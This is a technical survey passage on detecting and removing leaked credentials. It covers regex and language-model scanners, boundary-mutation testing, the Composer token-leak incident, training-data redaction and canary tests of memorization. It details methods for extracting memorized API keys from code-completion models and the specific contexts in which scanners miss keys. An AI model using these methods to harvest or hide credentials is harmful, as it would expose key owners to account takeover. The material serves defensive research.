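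In a test on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, this model recognized 1,463 of the secrets and raised four false alarms. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, was 0.985 out of a maximum of 1. Precision is the share of reported strings that really are secrets. The baseline, which used the patterns alone, had a precision of 50% because the patterns had flagged all 3,000 strings. That figure reflects the equal split Rahman and colleagues chose for the test. In the full collection, only 15% of the flagged strings are real secrets. If the model kept its error rates there, about 98.5% of its reports would be correct, so its advantage over the patterns alone would be even larger than in the test.

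The study is much less informative about passwords. Only 150 of the 15,084 secrets are passwords, and the model never receives one that the patterns missed. Rahman and colleagues even count it as a success that the model did not flag the hard-coded password "password" in a login function, because the string lacks the randomness of a real secret, but a thief could still log in with it.

The F1 score may also be somewhat inflated. *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild* counts only 4,014 true secrets in SecretBench, apparently because it leaves out duplicates. Rahman and colleagues divided the data at random, so copies of some test secrets were probably in the training data.

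Zhou and colleagues built a broader test from GitHub, the Python package registry PyPI and small programs that run inside the Chinese app WeChat. Their own scanner, KeySentinel, uses filters to find machine-generated secrets and a trained classifier to find those that people choose. It reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.37 for Gitleaks and 0.63 for OpenAI's older model o1. Gitleaks scored 0.59 on GitHub but only 0.16 on WeChat, so testing on GitHub alone can overstate how well a scanner works elsewhere.

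The strongest case for language models comes from secrets in ordinary sentences, which contain almost nothing for a pattern to match. For *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) wrote artificial comments like those researchers leave in the source files of their papers. One example gives a repository user name and adds that "the corresponding credential is Leaky5678". Of 25 language models, 13 found all 50 credentials in the test, while TruffleHog found four. Some of those models also raised many false alarms. Llama 4 Scout raised 43, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised none. The researchers then ran a cheaper model over the comments in 100,000 real papers for about $50 and, after checking by hand, confirmed explicit credentials in 47 cases.

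A smaller model can do this work on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free model that marks personal data and secrets directly in a text, without a pattern to select candidates first. On CredData it had a recall of 96.5% and a precision of 74.7%, measured on pieces of text rather than whole secrets. The model depends heavily on clues in the surrounding text. In short artificial examples, it found 70.8% of secrets when a phrase before the secret identified it, 41.6% when the phrase came afterwards, and 36.1% when there was none. It is therefore still likely to miss a bare password in a chat message. De Bourcy and colleagues also warn that it can miss secrets in new formats and raise false alarms on hashes and sample credentials.

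Speed is a reason to keep the patterns. Rahman and colleagues' model took 0.19 seconds per candidate on a fast graphics card, so a million candidates would take more than two days. *Argus* (2025) divides the work the same way, passing pattern matches to a language model as evidence for the model's decision.

### Testing a rule in different surroundings

Developers usually test a new pattern on one or two examples. Semgrep's example for GitHub tokens, for instance, is in double quotes after an equals sign, and its last character is a letter. But a pattern often also restricts which characters can appear next to the credential. If every example has the same surroundings, nobody will notice when the rule fails in others.

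*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) presents a systematic test for this. A program generates random credentials from the scanner's own pattern, so the rule should accept all of them. It then places each one in up to twelve contexts. Ten vary the surrounding code, for example by using single quotes, no quotes, a list, a function call or a web address. The other two make the credential end in an underscore or a hyphen, if its format allows that.

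The main scanner in the study was GitHub Autopilot, which Mishra wrote. It has 43 rules, 24 of which suited the method, and a fallback that reports random-looking strings at medium severity. Mishra tested 120 credentials for each rule in each context and recorded which rule had reported each one. This record was essential because, in a first attempt, the variable in the test code was called `SECRET`, which set off the scanner's generic rules and made every credential seem to be detected. When Mishra changed the name to `cfg_value`, the failures appeared.

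In each of the ten contexts that varied the code, the right rule reported at least 99.76% of the credentials. When the credentials ended in an underscore, it reported all of them. When they ended in a hyphen, it reported 52.33%, the fallback caught another 23.2%, and the scanner missed the remaining 24.5%. These percentages cover only the five rules whose formats allow a final hyphen, and all five were defective.

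The cause is the `\b` at the end of each of the five patterns, which matches only at a word boundary, where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is a boundary between a final `y` and a closing quotation mark, but not between a final hyphen and a quotation mark, because neither counts as part of a word. If the pattern prescribes an exact length, the rule therefore always misses a credential that ends in a hyphen. If it sets only a minimum length, the scanner can often drop the hyphen and match the rest, but then it reports a truncated credential.

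| Rule | Length in the pattern | Detection by the right rule with a final hyphen | Credentials affected in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SendGrid key | Fixed | 0% | 1 in 64, missed entirely |
| Google Cloud key | Fixed | 0% | 1 in 64, reported at lower severity |
| OpenAI key, newer format | Minimum | 84.2% | About 1 in 404 |
| JSON Web Token | Minimum | 88.3% | 1 in 548 or none, depending on the signature |
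| Google OAuth token | Minimum | 89.2% | 1 in 591 |

The last column accounts for how often a credential ends in a hyphen. If the last character is a random choice from 64, this happens once in 64 times. For the OpenAI key, this gives 1/64 × (1 − 0.842), or about 1 in 404. JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed tokens in three parts separated by full stops, never end in a hyphen if they use the common signature type HS256, because the last character then carries only four bits of the signature. The results for the three patterns with a minimum length are rather unstable. In ten repetitions, the right rule reported between 92.5% and 98.3% of the credentials, more than in any of the three results in the table, so the true failure rates are probably lower than the table shows.

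Mishra's first repair rejected any match followed by a hyphen or a word character. It fixed all five rules, but it made the SendGrid and Google Cloud rules miss every credential followed by a hyphen, as in `X-suffix`. The old patterns had found these credentials. The second repair, `(?![A-Za-z0-9_])`, rejects only matches followed by a letter, digit or underscore. It passed both tests and added no findings on real code. Rerunning the whole set of tests after a repair takes less than 20 seconds.

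### What the comparison of scanners shows

Gitleaks 8.21.2 handled final hyphens correctly but missed credentials for another reason. Many of its patterns list the characters that may follow a credential, including quotation marks, spaces and semicolons. The list omits commas, closing brackets, ampersands and several others. Gitleaks therefore finds an Amazon access key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but not in `f(AKIA...)`. When Mishra put credentials into a function call without quotes, Gitleaks missed six of the nine types it could otherwise detect. It also misses a key in a web address when another parameter follows it, which is a common way for keys to leak.

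TruffleHog 3.82.13 passed in every context but recognized only six of the ten credential types in the comparison. This was partly due to the test, because TruffleHog looks for an Amazon access key together with its companion secret. When Mishra supplied both, detection of these keys rose from 0% to 100%. Across the types TruffleHog covers, it detected 66.7% of single credentials and 82.8% of those in a realistic settings file.

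On one set of test credentials, Mishra's own scanner, GitHub Autopilot, found all ten types, Gitleaks found eight and TruffleHog found six. None of these differences is statistically significant. Each scanner found either all 40 examples of a type or none, so the 400 examples amount to only ten independent observations. Even the largest difference, the four types that GitHub Autopilot found and TruffleHog missed, has a *p*-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Mishra therefore does not rank the scanners.

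Which scanner raised the fewest false alarms depended on the text. On 700 prepared harmless lines, GitHub Autopilot raised 17 and the other two raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, GitHub Autopilot had the fewest findings, with 0.034 per thousand lines, compared with 0.208 for Gitleaks and 0.233 for TruffleHog. But one of those projects was GitHub Autopilot itself, which contains many imitation credentials for testing that its scanner has rules to skip. Without that project, GitHub Autopilot had 10 findings, only slightly fewer than Gitleaks with 12, while TruffleHog had 27.

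### How a format change made Composer leak tokens

Other programs also contain patterns for credentials, and an outdated pattern can do more harm there than in a scanner. GitHub issues installation tokens, which begin with `ghs_`, to apps and automated jobs that work on a repository. These tokens used to be 40 characters long, but on April 27, 2026, GitHub began introducing a format of about 520 characters, made up of the prefix, the app's number, an underscore and a JWT (GitHub, 2026). It advised developers to treat tokens as "opaque strings" and not to check them against fixed patterns. It expected the change to have no effect on existing automated jobs.

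Composer, a program that installs packages for PHP software, checked tokens against a pattern from 2021 that allowed only letters, digits, underscores and full stops. The signature in a JWT uses URL-safe Base64, which also includes the hyphen. A random 64-byte signature has about a 74% chance of containing at least one hyphen, and a 256-byte signature has a more than 99% chance. Composer rejected tokens containing a hyphen and printed an error message that included the whole token, according to Packagist's announcement of the fix (2026). The message went into the job's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

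GitHub replaces known secrets in logs with asterisks. It searches for the exact string, but Composer's error display broke long lines and inserted colour codes, so the token no longer appeared in one piece. Sansec's *Composer vulnerability leaks GitHub tokens, threatens PHP supply chain* (2026) reports logs in which one line showed asterisks and the next line the complete token. Users could be affected without doing anything unusual, because a popular add-on that sets up PHP for tens of thousands of public projects passes the token to Composer automatically.

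GitHub normally revokes these tokens within seconds of a job ending, but that is not always fast enough. In Sansec's test, it took less than two seconds to copy a token from a running job and use it to change the repository. Many PHP projects download packages from such repositories, so an attacker could have spread malicious code to those projects.

Two people reported the problem on May 12. Composer's maintainers released corrected versions the next day, and GitHub temporarily went back to the old format. OSV's *CVE-2026-45793* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. The new versions of Composer accept hyphens and no longer print a rejected token. Not printing the token matters more, because it also protects users the next time an issuer changes a format.

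### Who may rely on a token's format

A scanner may rely on the pattern that an issuer publishes, because it has no other way to recognize a token in a large body of text. A client, meaning a program that presents a token to a service, should store the token and send it unchanged. It gains little by checking the token first, because the service will decide anyway whether the token is valid. Even a generous length limit can fail. In 2021 GitHub advised allowing for 255 characters, and a database column of that size is too small for the new tokens.

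Scanners also need an update after such a change. An older version of Gitleaks, preserved in Debian's *github.go*, matches only tokens with exactly 36 letters or digits after `ghs_`. In the new format, an underscore follows the app's number, so this rule would miss the token. The failure is less serious than Composer's because the scanner doesn't expose anything itself, but leaks go unnoticed until someone corrects the rule.

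An issuer should therefore publish the new pattern before it issues the first token and give developers a way to test their programs. In a later notice, GitHub (2026) offered a setting that let developers request a token in either format. After correcting its guidance on May 26, it also recommended the pattern `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}` for old and new tokens. However, if a token ends a sentence, this pattern also matches the full stop, and a scanner that sends the match to GitHub for a validity check would send the wrong string.

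## Finding and removing secrets in training data

The developer of a language model can run the same scanners over a training corpus, the text from which the model will learn. A company can revoke a key it finds in its own code, but most keys a model developer finds belong to others. The developer can report these keys, but directly controls only whether the model trains on them.

Cleaning training data usually means scanning the text for likely secrets, removing duplicate documents, and then deleting, replacing or masking what the scan found. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for programming, recommends labelling a sample of the corpus, training a high-recall detector on it and running the detector over the rest. The same pass can drop documents that their owners have marked with a canary string.

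### What a web crawl contains

Many language model developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes how Truffle Security scanned the December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. The company ran TruffleHog on the archive's 90,000 files, using twenty servers, and found 11,908 live secrets, meaning secrets that the relevant service still accepted. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in a thousand. Nearly 1,500 were keys for the email marketing service Mailchimp that web developers had written directly into the code of their pages.

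Sixty-three percent of the live secrets appeared on more than one page. One key for Walk Score, which rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, occurred 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some software firms had used the same key on several clients' websites.

Truffle Security counted only secrets it could test because nobody can check the candidates from 400 terabytes by hand, and a successful login is strong evidence that a string is a real credential. Leon reports that far more strings looked like secrets but went unverified. The count therefore leaves out revoked keys and passwords for internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. This criterion is unsuitable for cleaning a training corpus, since a filter that removed only live keys would leave those passwords in. Training also treats live and revoked keys alike, so both can teach a model to write keys into code.

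The title of Leon's article claims more than the scan showed. Truffle Security searched a public archive and had no access to DeepSeek's training data. DeepSeek released its V3 model in the same month as this archive, so V3 is very unlikely to have been trained on it. Earlier archives probably contained many of the same keys, but developers select and filter pages before training, so this would not prove that a particular model trained on them.

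Truffle Security has since scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and training data. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that 6,003 datasets contained 221,303 different live credentials. One credential gave access to a store of personal data that Ayrey estimates covered 3.7% of the world's population. These datasets are closer to being used for training than a raw crawl is, though the scan does not show who trained on them.

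### What users paste into conversations

Developers also train models on people's conversations with earlier models. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched for secrets in WildCode, a set of 82,843 conversations in which ChatGPT wrote code. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from WildChat, a larger public collection.

Their patterns for strings such as `CLIENT_SECRET` matched 1,380 conversations. Many of the matches were placeholders that ChatGPT had inserted for the user to fill in. To remove these, the researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 artificial strings, half realistic keys and half placeholders. It used 43 features, of which entropy and the frequency of digits mattered most. The classifier left 209 conversations, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 111 of them contained real secrets. The user had supplied the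 secret in 84 of these, but those conversations contained only 34 different keys because some users had repeated their prompts.

The classifier correctly classified 99.7% of the artificial strings in its test, but only 53% of the real conversations it kept contained a real secret. The true number of conversations with a real secret may be above 111, because the researchers inspected only those the classifier kept. At the rate they found, a million coding conversations would include about 1,300 with a real secret.

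Agent logs may be worse. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 session logs that the company Alias Robotics collected from users of its security agent to train models. Users who knew the company was logging their prompts still "routinely" pasted live credentials and bearer tokens into them, though the paper gives no count. The company releases the logs to partners and selected customers, so any credential left in them reaches more people before anyone trains a model on them.

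### Removing duplicates

Truffle Security found 543,699 working credentials in The Stack v3, a collection of GitHub code that comes in a full version and a cleaned version meant for training. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns that the full version, with 224 million repositories, is unredacted and may contain API keys. Truffle Security's figure matches the full version, so it does not show how many credentials remain in the cleaned one.

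To make the training version, Hugging Face first stored identical files only once. It then looked for near-duplicates by breaking each file into overlapping runs of five text tokens. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in two files, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. Nobody can compute this for every pair among billions of files. Hugging Face therefore used MinHash, which applies 256 different hash functions to each file's runs and keeps the smallest result from each. Two files agree on any one of these results with probability *J*, so the share of the 256 that agree is an estimate of *J*. At a similarity of 0.7 its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 256), or about 0.03. An index of these short signatures proposed likely pairs, and Hugging Face checked each pair before grouping files with a similarity of at least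 0.7. The training version keeps one file from each group, normally the one whose repository has the most stars.

Removing near-duplicate files can also remove many different secrets. If fifty developers copied the same long configuration template and each inserted their own Skylark key, deduplication keeps one file and removes the other 49, along with their keys. But if one developer pasted the same key into fifty otherwise different programs, all fifty copies stay. To find them, the model's developer has to count how often the key itself appears across files.

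Deduplication is worthwhile because models memorize repeated text much more readily. *Merlin* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold, and a near-copy contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Duplicates can also weaken differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) notes that many copies together can still have a large influence.

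However, a model can leak a passage that occurs only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 texts in which the open model Comma, without any prompt, had reproduced at least 50 tokens in a row from its training data. The start of the copied passage occurred at least 100 times in that data in 40% of cases, but only once in 18%.

Developers can also change when in training the model sees text that may contain secrets. In *Hubble* (2025), models that saw sensitive passages only in the first quarter of training no longer reproduced them by the end, while models that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than usual. This suggests putting the text most likely to contain secrets first. The tested models had a billion parameters, and larger models memorize more.

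### Deleting, replacing or masking

Deletion removes the whole document or sample. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a set of tools for preparing training data, rejects any sample in which it finds a credential. This leaves no fragment of the secret, but it also discards the useful text around it, and every false alarm removes a whole sample.

Replacement puts a placeholder where the secret was. The model learns to write the placeholder there, but it still learns that a key belongs in that line of code, so it may keep the bad habit of hardcoding keys. A random imitation key would keep the text more natural but might teach the model to invent keys that set off scanners. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, replaces secrets in code files only within comments and quoted strings, so that the programs keep their structure. If a final check still finds a secret, the curators withhold the entire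 repository until someone has looked at it.

Masking leaves the secret in the text but excludes it from the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The model still processes the secret as context for what follows, but is not trained to predict the secret itself. Because the secret remains in the corpus, masking does not make the data safe to publish.

In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) compared all of these treatments except placeholders. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 11,250 conversations about programming. They had planted 100 invented private values (usernames, folder paths, account numbers and recovery credentials) in 10,000 of these conversations, one per conversation, with each value appearing in 100. They then gave the model roughly the first three quarters of each value and let it try 128 times to complete it.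 An attempt succeeded if it came close to the hidden part.

| Treatment of the selected tokens | Private values extracted | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 60.6% |
| Exclude from the loss | 2.3% | 66.9% |
| Exclude from the loss and hide as context | 4.0% | 67.7% |
| Reduce their effect on the weights to a quarter | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Delete every conversation containing one | 2.0% | 28.0% |

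The first two rows average three training runs and the others come from one run each, so small differences mean little. Deletion protected the values about as well as masking but ruined the model's performance. It left only 293 conversations, although 1,250 had contained no private value, so false alarms removed at least 957 harmless ones. Training then made about 77 passes through the remaining 293.

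The experiment is an extreme case, because nearly nine in ten conversations contained a private value. In Common Crawl, about one page in a thousand has a live secret, so a developer can delete the affected pages and lose little data. Masking or replacement makes more sense for agent logs and configuration files, where secrets may be common and the developer wants the surrounding text.

### How open code datasets redact keys

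*SantaCoder* (2023), an early open model for code, used the scanner detect-secrets to find keys in its training data. The scanner repeatedly flagged hashes as keys, so the developers skipped files in which more than 2% of lines mentioned "sha" or "hash" when removing keys. This preserved lists of hashes, but any real keys in those files stayed in the corpus.

Its successor, *StarCoder* (2023), replaced the patterns with StarPII, a model trained to label names, emails, keys, passwords and similar data. StarPII's first version reached an F1 of only 57% on keys, which the developers attributed to having just 308 labelled examples. After they added examples labelled by a model, StarPII outperformed the patterns. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) used StarPII unchanged on code and on discussions between programmers, but removed only email addresses from scientific papers. That step would have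 missed credentials like those Dubniczky and colleagues found in the comments of papers, unless the comments had already been removed.

StarPII is still in use. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, Hugging Face ran it on the training version of The Stack v3 and replaced what it found with placeholders, but warned that some keys may remain. If Hugging Face has not retrained the detector since 2023, its training data contains no examples of the formats that issuers have introduced since then.

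The effect of redaction on leaks is less clear. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, compared two versions of the open model OLMo-7B. The earlier version was trained on code from The Stack, and the later one on StarCoder's redacted code, in which 65% fewer snippets contained secret keys. The researchers showed each version code from its own training data and asked it to fill in the missing emails, phone numbers and keys. With ten attempts per prompt, the later version succeeded on 2.41% of prompts, a rate 29% higher than the earlier version's. With the most effective type of prompt, it also revealed keys more often.

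The total number of exposed keys may well have fallen after redaction, because the rate covers only items still in the corpus, and far fewer of those were keys. StarCoder's developers had not filtered phone numbers, and the later corpus contained 69% more of them. The rate is also hard to attribute to redaction because the two models differed in other ways and only a few dozen attempts succeeded. Neither model revealed any key when given ordinary programming and mathematics tasks. Still, a developer who had only counted the secrets in the two corpora would have predicted a lower rate.

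### Two newer filters

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, the small model that marks secrets in running text, assigns each token one of 33 labels. Each of eight categories, such as "secret" or "private email", has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of a passage of that kind, or as a whole passage by itself. The remaining label marks a token as harmless. A decoder then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, and users can adjust it to favour recall or precision.

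On CredData, the filter reached an F1 of 0.842 when de Bourcy and colleagues scored individual tokens, but only 0.617 when they required it to mark a secret's exact beginning and end. How much a boundary error matters depends on which part of the secret the filter misses. If it masks all of a Skylark key except the last four characters, the masked part is still far too long to guess. If it masks only `skylark_live_`, the whole random part stays in the corpus, and later scanners are less likely to recognize it without the prefix.

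Surprise Masking, also from OpenAI, needs no definition of a secret. A public model that has not seen the private data reads the text and computes how unexpected each short window of tokens is:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tⱼ | earlier tokens)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the window, usually four, and *p* is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. If the model gives every token in a line of ordinary code a probability of 1/2, the window scores 0.69. If it gives every token of a random key a probability of 1 in 10,000, the window scores 9.2. The method selects windows that score above a threshold, which the developer sets using labelled examples. In the fine-tuning experiment, the method masked a token only if it was in four overlapping selected windows, and then masked exact repeats of the selected text in other conversations belonging to the same invented person.

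Extraction of the recovery credentials fell from 74.7% to zero. Masking the same number of tokens at random hardly helped, and neither did the Privacy Filter. On CredData, the order was reversed. Surprise Masking reached an F1 of 0.471, better than Gitleaks and detect-secrets but behind the Privacy Filter and Samsung's scanner CredSweeper. (This test counted characters, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 0.842 above.)

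The method ranks credentials well, scoring a randomly chosen character from a credential above a randomly chosen other character 90% of the time. But there are so many more harmless characters that any threshold masks too many of them. That is tolerable in training, because a model loses little by not learning to predict a hash, but it would damage a dataset meant for publication.

Surprise Masking can also miss widely copied keys. If the public model has memorized a key from thousands of web pages, it assigns the key a high probability, so the key is not masked. Tyagi and colleagues do not regard content that a public model has already memorized as private, but the owner of a key that still works might.

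### What is left after filtering

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 different secrets and a filter with 95% recall removes 9,500 of them, leaving 500. If 490 of these occur once and the other ten occur 1,000 times each, the ten account for 10,000 of the 10,490 remaining occurrences, or about 95%. A model is also most likely to memorize those ten.

A filter that checks only the string itself gives the same result for every copy, so if it doesn't recognize a key's format, every copy stays in the training data. A classifier that also uses the context may detect a key on one page and miss it on another. If it misses each copy independently with a probability of 5%, then on average five of a key's 100 copies remain, and the probability that at least one remains is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

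Developers can fix much of this with little effort by removing every copy of a string once the filter has found one. The key then remains only if the filter misses all 100 copies. This works for long random strings, but not for passwords that are ordinary words. To find keys that the filter misses entirely, developers can list the most common random-looking strings and check them by hand in order of frequency, though many will be hashes.

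Removing every exact copy of a passage does not always stop a model from producing it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed 1,000 passages from a model's training data, and the model could still complete a significant number of them word for word. Near-copies or predictable wording could explain this. A random key is not predictable, so a model would need to have seen all or most of it somewhere to produce it.

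Removal can also expose other data. When researchers removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack and retrained their image classifiers, other examples became vulnerable, and privacy improved by a factor of two instead of the expected fifteen (*The Privacy Onion Effect*, 2022). *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that removing some email addresses made it possible to extract others from language models. Neither experiment used API keys. The effect may be weaker for keys because the random parts of two keys have nothing in common, while email addresses often share names and domains.

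## Testing whether a model has memorized a secret

Filtering leaves some secrets in the training data, but a model may not be able to reproduce every key it was trained on. A model's developer can measure the risk by planting training canaries before training and looking for them afterwards. Outsiders can't plant canaries, so they have to extract keys from the finished model and then work out which ones are real.

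### Ranking a planted secret

The canary test originated in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) by Carlini, Liu and colleagues. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the text. Because the nine digits were random, a model that had never seen the sentence would be no more likely to favor them than any other nine. When the researchers ranked all billion possible versions of the sentence by the probability the trained model gave each one, the version with the planted number came first.

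They express this rank in bits and call the result exposure:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

Here *N* is the number of possible secrets and *r* is the rank of the planted one. With a billion candidates, log₂ N is 29.9, so a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of about 30 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has 29.9 − 10.0, or about 20 bits. Unmemorized canaries can appear anywhere in the list, so about half have an exposure below 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses someone would need if they tried the candidates in the model's order.

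A model may rank a secret first and still not output it, so exposure can reveal memorization that ordinary use would not. The planted number was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by a single digit. But the planted number starts with 2, and the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0. Someone who let the model finish the sentence would have missed the planted number, although they could have recovered the rest of it if they already knew the first few digits.

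Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google model that completes sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' emails. They inserted each canary, a string of random words, between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorization. Even after 10,000 insertions, a canary's exposure reached only 10 bits, which put it in the top thousandth of the candidates. That exposure was far too low for the researchers' extraction methods to work. With a much smaller collection of Wikipedia text, five insertions were enough to make a canary extractable from the most accurate model. Other models trained with different settings were about as accurate but memorized less, so developers can use the test to choose settings.

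### Estimating the rank of a real token

Real tokens have too many possible values to rank them all. A Skylark key has 131 bits of entropy, or about 2.7 × 10³⁹ possible values.

The simplest way to estimate exposure is to score a random sample of a million keys that were never planted and count those to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as the canary. If there are 1,000, the canary is in about the top thousandth and its exposure is about 10 bits. If there are none, its exposure is probably around 20 bits or more, out of a possible 131, but the sample can't distinguish a canary that ranks first in the full list from one with 10³⁰ keys ahead of it.

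Carlini and colleagues' second method fits a skewed bell curve to the scores in the sample and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the canary's score. This can distinguish a canary that is barely ahead of the sample from one that is far ahead. The curve matched the scores of the nine-digit numbers almost perfectly. But for a Skylark key, the estimate would depend on the extreme end of the curve, where no sample is large enough to check the fit.

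Recent work still relies on samples. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted codes such as `PRJ-TQW7-2KMP`, chosen from 2⁴³ (about 8.8 trillion) possible codes. They ranked each planted code against 19,999 random ones, so the highest possible exposure was log₂ 20,000, or 14.3 bits. A code that ranked first in this sample could still rank behind a hundred million others in the full list, so the researchers also recorded whether the model output the code.

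### How the design of a canary changes the result

Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that paired an input with a desired answer. In canary examples, the answer always included a code, but the input included it only in some runs. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to sort bank customers' questions by topic, with four-digit codes as canaries. When the code was in the input, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 repetitions, because the model had learned to copy the code from there. When the code was only in the answer, the model had to memorize it, and median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 repetitions.

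A key in a source file is usually more like the hidden code, because nothing before it reveals its characters. A key that a user pastes into a conversation and the assistant repeats is more like the visible code, provided the developer trains only on the assistant's replies. Visible canaries would therefore probably understate the risk from source files. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing a model with the code visible, hidden and replaced by another to find out whether it is copying or remembering. If the model outputs the replacement, it is copying.

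The other canaries in the training data also affect the result. When every canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.4 bits, or a rank of about 970 out of 10,000. When the data also contained canaries repeated more often, the canaries that appeared four times reached a median rank of 1. A developer therefore cannot conclude from one test that four repetitions are safe.

Timing matters too, but its effect depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. For canaries that GPT-OSS-20B was trained on eight times, the table shows the median rank among 10,000 possible codes. The ranks are calculated from the exposure scores that Schwarzschild and colleagues report.

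| Learning rate | Canaries in the first fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 780 | 23 | 1 |
| Falling during training | 23 | 35 | 4,000 |

With a constant learning rate, the model remembered the latest canaries best. When the rate fell during training, the last examples hardly changed the weights, and the model remembered the early ones better. The *Hubble* experiments suggested putting risky text first, but doing so in a fine-tuning run with a falling rate could make memorization worse. A canary test should therefore use the same learning-rate schedule as the real training run.

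A developer also has to decide whether to plant the canaries before or after the data is cleaned. Realistic fake keys planted before cleaning test the filter and the model together, while keys planted afterwards test only the model.

### Real keys from code-completion tools

Canary tests measure how readily a model memorizes, but not which real keys it has memorized. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment in which GitHub Copilot had to fill in keys removed from public files, and they gave five other tools the same task. They used 50 files for each of 18 types of key, discarded suggestions that did not look like genuine keys, and searched GitHub for the remaining ones.

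| Tool | Plausible keys | Found on GitHub | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 7% |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 14% |
| Code Llama | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Stable Code | 52 | 11 | 21% |
| Gemini | 444 | 8 | 2% |
| ChatGPT | 94 | 4 | 4% |

The totals aren't a ranking of the tools by risk, partly because Copilot offered up to ten suggestions per prompt and CodeWhisperer only one. Gemini had the highest share of well-formed keys, at 81% of its suggestions. Almost none of those keys turned up on GitHub; a model can learn what a key looks like without memorizing any particular key.

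In 103 of Copilot's 200 matches, the key was the one the researchers had removed from the file. The other 97 keys came from somewhere else, so a developer can receive a stranger's key without reproducing the stranger's code. The true number of memorized keys is probably higher, because GitHub's search covers only the current main version of each repository.

Two of the test keys that Huang and colleagues tried worked, and both were examples from the public documentation of the payment company Stripe. A 2026 survey, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, states that commercial tools exposed "thousands of hard-coded credentials" from training code, at least two of which were still valid. This appears to refer to Huang and colleagues' experiment. If so, the survey counts every plausible key as a leaked one and treats two public examples as working secrets.

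### Signs of a memorized key

A GitHub search can confirm that a key is real, but not that it is invented. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence in the probabilities that a model gives to each token. They had the open model StarCoder2-15B complete keys in public code, then compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones. They counted a key as real if the service accepted it or if it appeared on GitHub as more than a usage example.

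When a model has memorized a key, it assigns low probabilities to the first few tokens and high probabilities to the rest. By the tenth token, the model gave the next token a probability above 0.9 in all 100 real Google keys. For the invented keys, many of the probabilities at that point were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. This is probably because the first few characters are enough to identify a memorized string, while nothing determines how an invented one should continue. Real keys also had a larger gap in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. Invented keys more often consisted of single-character tokens, and some were repetitive, which lowered their entropy.

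Nie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these signs and used it to steer five open models towards memorized keys. They tested the method on 1,200 public files, 200 for each of six types of key. It produced 1,076 real keys, compared with 230 for Huang and colleagues' method. Most of this improvement came from considering several continuations at once, since an ordinary search that did this found 845 keys without the classifier.

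The number of different keys may be lower than 1,076, because all five models received the same files and could have produced the same keys. But the total leaves out keys that had been revoked and deleted from GitHub, because neither check can detect them. Code Llama produced 358 of the keys, and Stable Code, the smallest model, produced 95. The most common type was Stripe's test key, which gives access only to a test environment.

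The signs indicate that a model has memorized a string, but they don't show that the string was ever secret. DeepSeek-Coder had memorized an example key ending in `EXAMPLE`, and the classifier mistook the key's tokens for those of a real secret. Partly for this reason, for this model, only 47% of the tokens the classifier labelled as real belonged to real keys.

### Keys from models that return only text

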